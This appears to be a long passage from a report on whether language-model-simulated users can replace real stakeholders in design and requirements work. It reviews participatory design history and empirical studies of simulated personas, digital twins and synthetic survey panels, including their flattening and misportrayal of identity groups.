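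Simulated stakeholders can stand in for real users mainly as a source of knowledge, which is also what researchers test them on. They do little to shape expectations. A nurse who helps try out a prototype finds out what the system can and can't do and tells her colleagues. If a model plays the nurse, the staff on the ward don't learn this. Simulation also doesn't make the workplace more democratic, because it gives nobody any rights.

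The argument that working with users gives designers better knowledge is plausible, but it rests on individual projects rather than controlled comparisons. Bjerknes and Bratteteig worked on one of these projects, Florence, which developed computer systems for Norwegian nurses between 1984 and 1987. The hospital kept using the pilot system after the project formally ended. The researchers involved at least two wards to keep one workplace from biasing the design. They concluded that a system must fit the organisation and even the physical layout of the place where people use it, so a team simulating a nurse would have to know which ward she works on.

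Kuhn and Winograd (1996), in *Participatory Design*, report that Tom Erickson of Apple proposed comparing levels of user involvement by how directly users deal with designers, how long they stay involved, how much of the system they consider and how much control they have over decisions. The early Scandinavian projects scored high on all four. A simulated user could comment on every part of a system throughout its development, but the real users would still have no contact with the designers and no control over decisions.

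### Who speaks for "the users"?

*Creating Conditions for Participation* (Bødker, 1996), written by a participatory design practitioner, describes what often went wrong once the method spread beyond the union projects. Management picked a few users, who had no support from their colleagues and could not start their own investigations. Often they could not call a meeting with fellow workers during working hours, and many kept their full normal workload. Management still made the decisions, but these users were now committed to the system, and designers treated what they said as the view of "the users" as a whole.

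This arrangement is uncomfortably close to using a simulated stakeholder. In both cases the designers get answers they can attribute to the users, though the users as a group have not agreed to them. A real person in that position at least knows the job and can complain about the arrangement. But a company that already consults people this way would lose less by switching to a model than the history of Örebro suggests.

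Unions did not solve the problem of representation either. The graphic workers in UTOPIA spoke for skilled typographers, but newspapers also employed typists, mostly women, who keyed in the journalists' articles. The typists' jobs depended on journalists not using computers themselves. One of the project's reports discussed how the typists could benefit from the new technology by taking on some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig find it difficult to see any effect of this discussion in the work agreements the project approved. They conclude that UTOPIA did not contribute to a democracy in which all stakeholders have a voice. They similarly criticize their own project for concentrating on a single profession.

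The early projects also depended on unusual conditions. Lundin points out that UTOPIA had public funding, a state-owned supplier and newspapers sympathetic to the labour movement, and probably would not have happened without them. Ehn admits that ordinary companies did not provide such conditions, "not even in Scandinavia". Bødker and Kyng write that when the unions weakened, people kept using the techniques but largely forgot the idea of promoting democracy together with strong partners.

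Bødker tried to adapt the approach to the new conditions at a branch of the Danish labour inspectorate, where 40 to 50 people, including managers, took part in a project that began in 1990. The researchers relied on informal arrangements and trust. Then a new manager arrived who shared neither the trust nor the experience, and Bødker wished they had defined everybody's role more clearly at the start. Written rights, unlike goodwill, remain in place when a manager leaves.

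Ehn reports that most users in these projects found design work boring, and some were bored enough to drop out. He agrees with the management theorist Russell Ackoff that people will take part successfully only if it makes a difference to them, the results are likely to be implemented and the work is fun. Teams that use a simulation to spare users a tedious round of questions therefore do them a small favour, as long as they still invite users when something is at stake.

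### The stand-ins that came before

Most software teams have never had a union as a partner or several years for a project, as UTOPIA did. They have used human stand-ins for absent users, so a fair comparison would measure language models against those stand-ins as well as against UTOPIA at its best.

The persona is the most familiar of these. One weakness is that a vivid profile can describe almost nobody. If a persona has ten unrelated characteristics, each of which fits half of the real users, fewer than one user in a thousand will match all ten. Real characteristics tend to go together, so the true figure will usually be higher, but it can still be very low.

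Some teams have a customer representative instead. Extreme Programming, a method that became popular around 2000, calls for a customer to work alongside the programmers and answer their questions. This person can correct a misunderstanding within minutes, which a persona can't. But the customer's employer chooses the representative, so Bødker's complaint about hand-picked users applies too.

Designers often simply ask themselves what they would want. The sociologist Madeleine Akrich called this the "I-methodology". It takes no extra effort and works well enough when programmers build tools for programmers, but much less well for a hospital assistant whose users are ill, frightened or eighty years old.

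Imagining yourself in a user's place may not help you understand them much better. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments in which some participants were told to adopt another person's perspective before predicting that person's feelings, preferences or attitudes. Most people expected this to improve the predictions, but there was no consistent evidence that it did. If anything, accuracy fell slightly. In the last experiment, accuracy rose when participants learned the other person's views by talking with them.

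Carers and relatives, who answer for patients too ill to answer for themselves, have the best claim of any stand-ins to know the person. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and surrogates tried to predict their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed their wishes with them beforehand.

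So people who may have known a patient for decades still got about a third of the answers wrong. That accuracy is low enough that a language model might well beat it on some questions. The figure comes from choices about medical treatment, often at the end of life, so it gives only a rough idea of how well a daughter would predict which reminders her father wants on his phone. Even so, a team that tests a simulated patient should ask relatives the same questions, because relatives are the likely alternative to the model unless the patients can answer for themselves, in which case the team could ask them directly.

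## Do simulated stakeholders ask for what real ones ask for?

Researchers could test this directly by collecting requirements from real people, having a model write its own, and comparing the two lists. Few have done so, because collecting requirements takes the time and money that simulation is meant to save. More have tested whether a model can predict how people will rate something, which is an easier task and has produced the best results.

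### A list that took 18 months to make

A European project planning a secure system for health and genetic data gathered 366 requirements over 18 months from the research literature and from about 60 participants in surveys, workshops and focus groups. Resendez, Hornback and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware LLMs for Healthcare Requirements Engineering*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro against these requirements.

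In every prompt, the researchers described the planned system and asked for its requirements. They did not specify how long each requirement should be, which left the level of detail up to the models.

The researchers tested each model with no background material, with a summary of the project proposal and with research literature. In each condition, the model answered as a paediatrician, as a geneticist or with no assigned role. The researchers based the two expert roles on the public biographies and publications of real experts, which gave the models far more information than MARE's "Alice" did. They ran each of the 27 combinations of model, material and role 50 times.

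On average, between 0.58% and 5.33% of a model's requirements matched something on the human list, depending on the combination of model, role and background literature. Gemini had the highest match rate when it played a geneticist and was given no literature. Overall, the roles made little difference. The literature mainly shortened the lists, and models wrote more than three times as many requirements without it as with it.

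Percentages this low look damning, but they depend heavily on what counts as a match.

### How close is close enough?

Resendez and colleagues compared requirements by cosine similarity. Software turns each requirement into an embedding, the same kind of number list that Ataei and colleagues used to measure variety among Elicitron's campers. It then treats the two lists as arrows and calculates how nearly they point in the same direction:

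cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides by the arrows' lengths. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0. For lists of two numbers instead of the usual hundreds, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96. A generated requirement counts as a match if its score with its closest counterpart among the 366 is at least 0.70.

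A threshold of 0.70 can be strict, because people express the same need in different words and at different levels of detail. A patient at the hospital with the chat assistant might say, "My husband mustn't find out what I'm being treated for." An analyst would probably group this with the requirement not to disclose a mental-health diagnosis to a relative without explicit consent. But the two sentences share almost no words and could easily score below 0.70. All the measures were automatic and no human read the pairs, so some genuine matches probably went uncounted.

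The percentages also don't show how far the other requirements fell below the threshold. A requirement that scores 0.69 counts the same as an unrelated one, so it is hard to tell how much of the low result comes from the threshold and how much from real differences in content.

### Precision is not recall

The percentages above measure precision, the share of the generated requirements that match the human list. A team that wants to know what it would miss needs recall, the share of the human list that the generated requirements cover.

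Suppose that patients have given the hospital ten requirements. One model writes five, of which four match. Three of those four are versions of the same demand for consent, so the four cover only two of the patients' ten. Precision is 80% and recall is 20%. Another model writes a hundred requirements, and eight of them match, each a different one. Its precision is only 8%, but its recall is 80%. If someone is willing to read through the list and discard the 92 that don't match, the long list is much better. If the output goes straight into the specification, the long list would add 92 requirements that no patient asked for, and the short list would leave out eight of the ten they did ask for.

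The models' low precision very nearly rules out good recall here, but only because their lists were also short. Claude wrote the longest, averaging about 93 requirements when it had no background material. Even if each had matched a different item, they would have covered only a quarter of the 366 items. Claude's best precision in any condition was 2.74%, and at that rate 93 requirements would contain two or three matches, which is less than 1% of the 366 if each match covers one item.

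Running a model many times and pooling the results helps only if the runs differ. Resendez and colleagues found that repeated runs were almost identical by their measure, with similarity scores of about 0.98, which they take as a sign that the models keep producing a narrow range of requirements. They may be right, but the measure averages all the requirements in a run into a single embedding before comparing runs, so two lists about health data could have nearly the same average even if few individual requirements matched.

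A bigger problem is that we don't know how well one real paediatrician, writing alone for an hour, would have matched the list. The 366 requirements came out of a year and a half of workshops and negotiation. Some may not have occurred to anyone at the start, so it is a bit unfair to expect them from a model playing a single expert. The list is also incomplete, so a generated requirement that matches nothing on it could still be a good idea that 60 people overlooked. Resendez and colleagues suggest bringing generated requirements to workshops to start discussion, which seems a sensible use for them given their low precision.

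### Students and chatbots on the same task

In an experiment at an American university, 66 first-year engineering and computer science students attended a lecture on requirements, then had 20 minutes to write requirements for a design problem. Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude worked on the same problem, with and without a persona prompt to answer like student engineers.

The students covered a wider variety of requirements and wrote more about forces, safety and cost. The chatbots wrote more about energy, materials, production and maintenance, especially when they had the persona. A verb appeared in 98.5% of the students' requirements, 38% of the chatbots' requirements without the persona and 33% with it. The students gave a target value, such as a maximum weight, in 22% of their requirements, and the chatbots in about 3%.

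Much of this gap may come from the study's design. The students had just learned in a lecture how to phrase a requirement, while the chatbots had no such instruction. Sixty-six people will also produce a wider range of requirements than four chatbots. The students wrote 842 requirements in total and the chatbots 159, but that is about 13 per student and, if each chatbot answered each prompt once, about 20 per chatbot answer.

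More importantly, the students weren't stakeholders. They were told to imagine working for a design firm and, like the chatbots, were guessing what somebody else would need. The experiment is reasonable evidence about who writes more complete requirements in 20 minutes, but it can't show whose guesses were more accurate.

Comparisons of quality have a similar limit, because a user story can be clear and consistent and still describe a need that nobody has. *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality*, for example, had ten models write user stories by emulating customer interviews, and compared the quality of those stories with that of stories by domain experts and students.

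*LLM-id kui kasutajakogemuse uuringu tööriist* ("LLMs as a tool for user-experience research"), a student thesis from the University of Tartu, compared personas and scenarios from ChatGPT with material from real participants. ChatGPT's versions contained fewer concrete tasks, left out some steps and included things that no participant had mentioned.

### Predicting what people will buy

The strongest positive result comes from a study of personal care products such as toothpaste, *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), who worked at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, had 57 surveys, each about one new product. In these surveys, a total of 9,300 Americans had rated how likely they were to buy the product on a scale from 1 to 5.

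Their simulated consumers ran on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly for a number, the models usually answered 3, while real people mostly chose 4 or 5. So they instead gave the model a consumer's age, income and other details, showed it a slide presenting the product, and had it write a sentence or two about whether that consumer would buy it. Software then compared the text's embedding with those of five anchor statements, one for each rating, and spread the answer over the scale according to its similarity to each anchor. An answer like "I'd probably buy it" might count partly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

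This worked much better. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of ratings have the same distribution, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 to 0.88. The simulated consumers also reached 90% of human test–retest reliability. This figure is a ratio of two correlations, not the share of answers that were right. Maier and colleagues split the people in each survey randomly into halves and correlated the two halves' average ratings across the 57 products. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the average correlation as the ceiling. They then divided the correlation between the simulated and human averages by that ceiling. If the human halves correlated at 0.7, for example, a score of 90% would mean that the simulated averages correlated with the human ones at 0.63.

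The ceiling was necessary because average ratings clustered so closely around 4.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.1, that some of the differences between products were noise no method could predict. Under those conditions, 90% is impressive, and a conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys reached only 65% on the other half.

However, Maier and colleagues adjusted the anchor statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, and they acknowledge that the anchors might do worse on others. They also think the method probably works for oral care because the models' training data contains so many reviews and forum posts about it. They warn that it won't produce valid preferences in fields where people have written little. That warning may apply to a hospital assistant that nobody has used yet.

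In a side experiment, they left out the consumers' personal details. Gemini's ratings then looked even more like the human ones, with a distribution score of 0.91, but its ability to tell popular products from less popular ones fell to 50% of the ceiling. The distributions were similar because Gemini now rated all the products highly, and people had also rated them fairly highly. A team that checks only whether simulated answers have a realistic spread could therefore approve a panel that is poor at predicting which products people prefer.

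### Why rating is easier than asking

The company had already thought of each product and described it on a slide, so the simulated consumers only had to react to it on a five-point scale. Averaging also helps, because each survey had between 150 and 400 respondents, and a model that overestimates one consumer's interest and underestimates another's can still get the average right.

None of this applies when a team asks what a system should do. There is no slide, and the number of possible answers is practically unlimited. Averages are of little use because nobody can average a request for larger text with a worry about reminders that light up a shared phone. A requirement may also matter a great deal even if only one person in fifty would think of it. The Colgate-Palmolive study is encouraging for teams that already have a list of possible features and want to know which are popular, but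 it has little bearing on whether a model could have written the list.

Even for ratings, the success is in predicting groups rather than individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen (2026) tested four models, ranging from one with 8 billion parameters to a frontier system, on two sets of real survey data. None predicted individuals better than the strongest of several statistical baselines that Chen had fitted to human answers. On questions about values in different cultures, all four did much worse than that baseline.

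### Real workers and their doubles

Wang and Siu, two researchers at Adobe, tested people and simulations on ideas for AI tools, which are much closer to this report's subject. For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (2026), they interviewed 51 American office workers about how they handled documents. The workers then rated and discussed four ideas: a tool that answered questions about several documents at once, one that highlighted important passages, one that turned documents into audio, and one that carried out tasks by itself. Three days later they rated the same ideas again, which showed how consistent their own ratings were.

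GPT-4o simulated each of the 51 workers using that worker's interview. As a group, the simulated workers answered much like the real ones. On the seven-point questions, answers would have to shift by an average of 0.23 points to turn the human distribution into the simulated one, not much more than the 0.18 points between the workers' own two attempts. Without any information about the worker, GPT-4o answered 6 almost every time, and the average shift rose to 1.06 points.

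The interviews made the doubles more realistic as a group, but didn't make individual doubles resemble the workers they were based on. The doubles predicted a given worker's ratings much less accurately than the worker's own second attempt did, and not significantly better than GPT-4o did with no information about the worker.

Running a double cost $1.27 per idea, or about $5 for all four, while paying a person to rate all four in a half-hour session cost $12.50. But each double also needed an interview, which Wang and Siu scheduled for 90 minutes at $25 an hour. A team would have to reuse the interviews several times before it saved money on participant payments.

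Wang and Siu also compared what people and doubles said about the audio tool, and the main themes were very similar. Both groups liked the idea of listening to long documents on a commute, worried about accuracy and privacy, and wanted the tool to work with the software they already had. A designer could have learned all of this from the simulated answers alone.

The designer would not have learned from the doubles how many workers didn't want the tool. About 30% of the workers rejected it outright, some saying they would never use it at work. Only one double was comparably sceptical, and the others offered suggestions for improvement even when they criticised the tool. The workers were also more specific. One pointed out that the tool ran only on a phone, while most of the job was done at a computer. When the workers discussed accuracy, they cited mispronounced medical terms and wrong ratios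 in financial reports, whereas the doubles made general remarks about strong security.

This is a serious loss for a specification. "The tool shall be accurate" is a theme, and developers can't build or test anything from it until somebody explains which errors matter. And if nearly a third of the staff want nothing to do with a feature, the specification should probably require that they can turn it off.

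### Fewer different answers

In October 2026, the user-research consultancy Nielsen Norman Group published *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents*, a survey that found a similar loss of variety on a much smaller question. The question came from an earlier survey of 604 technology and design professionals. It describes someone who studies people's needs and turns the findings into recommendations for a product, and asks which field this work belongs to. The consultancy put the same question to 120 simulated professionals on the commercial platform Synthetic Users.

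The real and simulated respondents both led to the conclusion that no other name has displaced "UX" (user experience). About 70% of the real respondents used a UX-related term, compared with 84% of the simulated ones. The difference was statistically significant but would not have changed anybody's decision.

The simulated answers, however, contained far fewer different terms. Nielsen Norman Group calls this mode collapse, meaning that a model keeps producing its most likely answers and few others. Part of the gap must come from sample size, because 604 respondents will turn up more rare answers than 120. The platform also reworded the question at times and produced long interview-style replies where people had written short ones. But the percentages show the same pattern regardless of sample size: 30% of the people used no UX term, compared with 16% of the simulated respondents.

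How much this matters depends on why the team is asking. Someone who wants to know the most popular name for a profession loses nothing when the rare answers disappear. Someone who is looking for requirements may lose the answers that made the survey worth running. Requesting all the users at once, as Elicitron does, makes the answers more varied, but not necessarily in the ways that real people's answers vary. (Whether the missing answers belong mainly to particular groups of people is the subject of the next section.)

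### A simulated user that receives its answers

The other encouraging result comes from software engineering. In *ReqElicitGym*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user to test how well language models conduct requirements interviews. To check the simulated user, they replayed 33 interviews between humans, with 555 questions or remarks from the interviewers, and had it respond in place of the human customer. They then compared when the simulated user and the customer each revealed a requirement.

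Agreement was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance alone would produce. The simulated user rarely revealed a requirement too early (8%) and sometimes withheld one that the human had revealed (13%).

But the simulated user didn't have to come up with any requirements. Its prompt specified whether the interviewer's latest question was relevant to a hidden requirement and, if so, which one, so it only had to reveal that requirement in a natural way. The high agreement shows that a model can follow these instructions and behave in an interview much as a person would. That is useful for testing interviewers, but it isn't evidence that a model can identify what a customer needs.

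The interviews with human customers came from a university course in which tutors played the owner of a hair salon or a ski resort. As in the trial by Binkhonain and Alharbi, the simulation was compared with human role-play rather than with real users.

Jin and colleagues then let seven models interview the simulated user about 101 planned websites. Doctoral students had removed details from a complete description of each site, and the interviewer had to recover them. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, recovered 32% on average. GPT-5.2 used nearly all of its 20 permitted turns and recovered 13%. Hardly any model asked about visual style, so requirements about colours and layout almost always stayed hidden.

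These figures measure recall, and they are low even though the software checked every question against a list of the requirements still missing and told the simulated user which one to reveal. A team that has one model interview another without such a list would also lose any need that the simulated stakeholder doesn't come up with. When a question doesn't concern a hidden requirement, the simulated user is instructed to reply politely that it doesn't care, whereas real customers sometimes discover that they care about something they had never considered until they were asked.

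## Which people do simulated stakeholders misrepresent?

Sighted people probably wrote much of what is online about blind people, so a model asked to speak as a blind patient may produce what sighted people imagine a blind patient would say. It may also give all blind patients the same opinions, or bring up blindness in response to unrelated questions, such as one about parking.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tests for all three errors: misportrayal, flattening, and essentialising, which means treating an identity as a fixed set of characteristics. The study appeared in a journal in 2025, but the model answers date from the summer of 2023.

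### Insiders, outsiders and models

Wang and colleagues recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, based on race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of a different group would. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-4, the same questions and told them to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America. They then used six measures of similarity to see whether the models' answers were closer to those of the group's members or to those of the people imagining them.

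One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the models' answers were again closer to the outsiders' in more than half of the comparisons for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. The same was true for women and Generation Z, but not for White people. When asked about immigration, one model playing a person with impaired vision wrote that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border".

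The effect disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively. So it is less of a concern for a team that has simulated users label data than for one that asks them about their lives.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst for groups that outsiders mention more often than insiders do. Online text rarely identifies its author's race or disability, and text that names a group may well come from someone outside it. White people seldom mention being White, which might explain why they had the highest score on the first question. Misportrayal therefore affects majority groups too, though it probably does more harm to people who are used to others speaking for them. Blindfolding sighted people to learn about blind people, as in the 2007 tent interviews, is an older form of the same mistake.

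Flattening was more widespread. On every question, all four models gave less varied answers than people in the same group, by nearly every measure. The researchers sorted answers into five categories, and a hundred answers from GPT-4 typically covered only three. Models playing non-binary people often produced complaints that others ignored their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", though one real participant used both "he" and "they".

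GPT-4 sometimes essentialised identities crudely. When playing a Black woman, it opened replies with "Hey girl!" or "Oh, honey", and when playing a White man, it opened with "Hey buddy".

### Three attempts at a remedy

To reduce misportrayal, Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because people's writing appears with their names more often than with racial labels. For Black men and women, this usually moved the answers closer to the insiders', though not all the way and not with every model. It helped less with White men and women. It can't help with two of the groups the models misportrayed most consistently, because no name indicates that somebody is non-binary or has impaired vision.

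They tried to reduce flattening by raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. GPT-4's wording was not as varied as people's until the temperature reached 1.4, and then only because the model had started to produce nonsense. Its answers were still less varied in meaning than people's.

Sometimes a team only wants a wide range of ideas, for example about how a new app might cause harm. The researchers compared personas based on race, gender, age or disability with personas based on star signs, personality types or invented details such as a cat named George. Every model could reach its widest range of answers without the sensitive attributes, so a team can get varied ideas without asking a model to impersonate a Black woman. This doesn't show that the ideas resemble anyone's real concerns, because the test compared the models only with each other.

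### How an average can be right and the groups wrong

Suppose the hospital asks ten patients how comfortable they would be if its assistant reminded a relative about their appointments. They answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very). The developers then put the same question to ten simulated patients of the same ages.

| | Five older patients | Five younger patients | Average of all ten |
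|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (average 3.0) | 1, 3, 4, 5, 5 (average 3.6) | 3.3 |
| Simulated | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 (average 2.2) | 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 (average 4.4) | 3.3 |

The overall averages are identical, but the gap between the age groups has grown from 0.6 to 2.2 points, and the answers within each group are closer together. The developers might therefore send reminders to relatives by default for younger patients only. That default would be bad for the younger patient who answered 1, and the simulated answers included no one like that patient.

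Statisticians summarise this as the share of the variation that group membership explains:

share explained = variation between groups / total variation

Age explains 4% of the variation in the real patients' answers and 86% in the simulated patients' answers. These percentages are the variation between age groups divided by the total variation. The total is the sum of the squared differences between each answer and the overall average, which is 22.1 for the real patients and 14.1 for the simulated ones. The variation between groups is the same sum with each answer replaced by its group's average, which is 0.9 for the real patients and 12.1 for the simulated ones.

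The opposite error would also leave the average unchanged. If seven simulated patients answered 3 and three answered 4, the average would still be 3.3, but the age groups would barely differ.

Chen found the first pattern in real survey data. Among Americans, the share with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real answers, but explained up to 67% in the simulated ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically made the gaps between groups more than twice their real size. It also misidentified the most extreme group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. Yet when the models gave a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, their totals for the American questions were very close to the real ones.

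The Nielsen Norman Group survey on what to call UX work seems to show the second pattern. The figures by job appear in Pipeline Mag's *Synthetic Users Match the Headline and Get the Segments Wrong* (2026), a trade article written by AI, so they deserve some caution. It reports that 93% of simulated product managers used a UX term, compared with 44% of real ones. Real product managers were about 26 points below the average for all real respondents, while simulated ones were 9 points above the simulated average, so the simulation both shrank and reversed the difference.

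### Following the profile too closely

A study that matched each simulated person with a real one makes these two results easier to reconcile. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini each participant's profile, including personal values, and had the models answer 15 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion.

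The profile explained 19% of the variation in real participants' answers. On the same scale, it produced 2.4 times as much variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 3.2 times as much in Gemini's. The simulated answers were closer than real people's to the typical answer for a profile, but they correlated only weakly with the answers of the person being simulated (0.28 and 0.26).

Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The models relied on a few items in the profile, especially whichever was closest in meaning to the question. If that item matters little in real life, as with politics and banks, the simulation exaggerates the gap between groups. If nothing in the profile seems relevant, the simulation may give different groups much the same answer. That might have happened with the product managers, although nobody has tested it.

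The hospital's first prompt had this problem because the developers mentioned that the patient worried about who saw her records, which more or less supplied the answer to their question.

Removing the detail that causes the problem may not help much. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential item, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions. Running the depressed patient's profile a hundred times is also a poor substitute for asking a hundred patients with depression, because repeated runs of the same profile produced only 12% of the variation among real people that the profile doesn't explain.

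*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), whose authors declare a commercial interest in simulated panels, similarly concludes that matching a population's totals cannot show that a panel simulates individuals. When the simulated respondents had to commit to particular answers, they never chose about half of the available options. When they were asked for probabilities instead, every option received some probability.

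### Have newer models solved the problem?

Wang and colleagues predicted that newer models would not easily overcome these limitations as long as developers trained them to predict the most likely continuation of ordinary online text. Their prediction did not cover other kinds of training, such as training on text that records who wrote it.

The prediction about flattening has held up well so far. Chen found that Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the influence of demographics more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), whose current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, provides the best evidence. When Opus had only demographic details, the spread of its answers was 70% of the spread among real people. On this measure it did worse than the older GPT-4o, which had shown little of this narrowing.

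Different training data did help. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, survey responses and answers to the questions it would later predict. On eight measures of distortion, this typically removed 69% of the error Opus made when given only demographics. Fine-tuning with demographics in place of the interviews and surveys removed 28%.

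Misportrayal is harder to judge because none of these later studies compared a model's answers with outsiders' imitations of a group. Newer models may be better at sounding like insiders, but the evidence on that still comes from 2023.

### A stereotype can be flattering

In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with simulated people who have Down syndrome. Persona-L combines details such as age and occupation with a list of abilities and supports, and draws on publicly available material. Ten caregivers and specialists judged the results.

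The interviews indicated that stereotypes could come from the interface and the tone of a reply as well as the model's training data. It was also hard to agree on what counts as a stereotype. People often describe those with Down syndrome as friendly, affectionate and cheerful, but Wu and colleagues point out that such praise can reduce a person to a narrow range of emotions. It also creates a practical problem for a design team, because a persona that is always cheerful is unlikely to complain about the product.

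The researchers added a detector that highlights suspicious sentences and explains why. It scored 99% on stereotypes about Down syndrome, but the test data contained only 34 examples of them, and GPT-4 had generated most of the Down syndrome sentences from 30 originals. The detector may have learned to recognise the way GPT-4 writes stereotypes.

Caregivers can notice errors that a designer would miss, but they are outsiders too. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives may campaign for medical treatment while autistic people would prefer accommodations and less stigma. Wu and colleagues hope to involve people with Down syndrome more closely in future versions.

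### People whom nobody thinks to simulate

A model can misrepresent blind patients only if someone asks it to simulate them. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 papers that used simulated personas, published at leading AI conferences between 2023 and April 2025. In 43% of the papers, the personas stood for an undefined general population. Only 35% discussed whether the personas were representative.

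About half of the papers mentioned no demographic attributes in their main text. Gender appeared in 25 papers, age in 19 and race or ethnicity in 17, but disability in only five and sexual orientation in three. Three papers were about healthcare populations such as people with diabetes. A third of the papers reused existing persona collections unchanged, so an omission in one popular dataset can spread to many studies.

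Batzner and colleagues reviewed AI research, much of it about personalising chatbots. Product teams may do better than the researchers because they usually know who their customers are. But a hospital that downloads a ready-made set of personas is unlikely to find many patients among them.

A panel that covers everyone may still be much less accurate about some people than others. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared simulated Koreans with a national survey of media habits. With Gemini, the errors about streaming, short videos and social networks grew through the middle and older age groups. The errors for different groups were as much as 39.5 percentage points apart, excluding teenagers, whose ages didn't match between the two samples. A panel that was reasonably accurate about people in their twenties could therefore badly mislead a team designing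 an app for pensioners.

### Simulating individuals instead of groups

The best reply to these criticisms is that a team can simulate a particular person instead of a group. It can interview that person and have a model answer as them, including the details that don't fit a stereotype of their group.

Park and colleagues did this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants also completed the General Social Survey (a long-running American survey of attitudes), a personality test, five economic games with real money and five experiments, and repeated these measures two weeks later.

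With only demographic details, Opus predicted 60.4% of the survey answers correctly. Giving everyone the most common answer would have scored 59.3%. Adding the interview raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the person's other survey answers as well raised it to 72.8%. When asked again, participants gave the same answer as before 79.5% of the time.

That is a real improvement, and it also reduced the distortions. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread. The accuracy gap between people with different levels of education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. Personas based on a short paragraph that participants wrote about themselves did no better on the survey than demographics, so the length of the self-description seems to matter.

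The study's first version became known for a figure of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this measured the simulations' accuracy relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, not the share of answers the simulations got right. Simulations based only on demographics scored about 70% on the same scale. The 85% is less impressive than it sounds because, on the current figures, predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%.

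The interviews did not help with the economic games. No version that relied on prompts alone predicted how people would share or risk money better than predicting the average choice. The simulated players stayed too close to the choices that would earn them the most. This matters when specifying a system whose users will have to pay, share or cooperate, because what people say about themselves may not reveal what they will do.

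### Digital twins on new questions

A larger test was much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins", models of particular individuals, from each person's answers to more than 500 questions. In an earlier test, such twins had matched people's answers 88% as well as the people matched their own when asked again. The researchers invited the same people to join 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation, with 164 outcomes in total.

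A twin's accuracy score measured how close its answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six and scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748. Models with only 14 demographic details averaged 0.746, models with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Information about the person therefore added only 0.014 to the twins' average score.

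The twins did somewhat better at telling people apart. Their answers correlated with those of their human counterparts at about 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Peng and colleagues note that this is about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence. The twins' average answers were off by roughly as much as the average of ten randomly chosen people would be. That might be good enough for a rough first impression, but most teams could ask ten real people instead.

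Park and colleagues got better results partly because of what they asked about. Their interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring another four in ten, even after the researchers had removed questions that overlapped too much. Many of Peng and colleagues' studies, by contrast, used new material. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Siu's interviews with office workers covered the same subject as the tools the workers rated, yet did little to improve predictions about individuals. A model newer than GPT-4o might do better.

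Both approaches need the real person first. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. A shorter interview may be enough, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when they removed a random 80% of each transcript, which would leave about 24 minutes of conversation. But the hospital could use that time to ask a patient about its assistant directly, so a twin, like Wang and Siu's doubles, is worth making only if the team reuses it.

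Twins also help little with people who are hard to recruit. If no one has interviewed an elderly migrant who is deaf, there is no transcript to build a twin from, and the team has to guess her views again from her age, origin and deafness.

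## Can a model supply knowledge that people have not put into words?

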